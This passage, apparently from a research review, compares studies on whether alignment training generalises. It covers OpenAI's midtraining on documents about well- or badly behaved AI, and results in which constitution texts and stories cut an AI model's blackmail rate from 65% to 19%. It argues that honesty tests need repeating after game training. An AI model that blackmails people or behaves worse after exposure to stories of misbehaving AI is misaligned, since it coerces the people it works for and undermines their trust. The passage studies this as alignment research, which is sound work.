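Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning. In more realistic tests of conversation and tool use, the choice of documents made little difference.

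Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. Texts about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This result may differ from OpenAI's partly because Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments themselves targeted harmless behaviour. Training on 1830 or Diplomacy is closer to OpenAI's reasoning stage, since it rewards success at a task rather than good conduct. A developer would therefore need to repeat the honesty tests after the game training, even if the model had passed them before.
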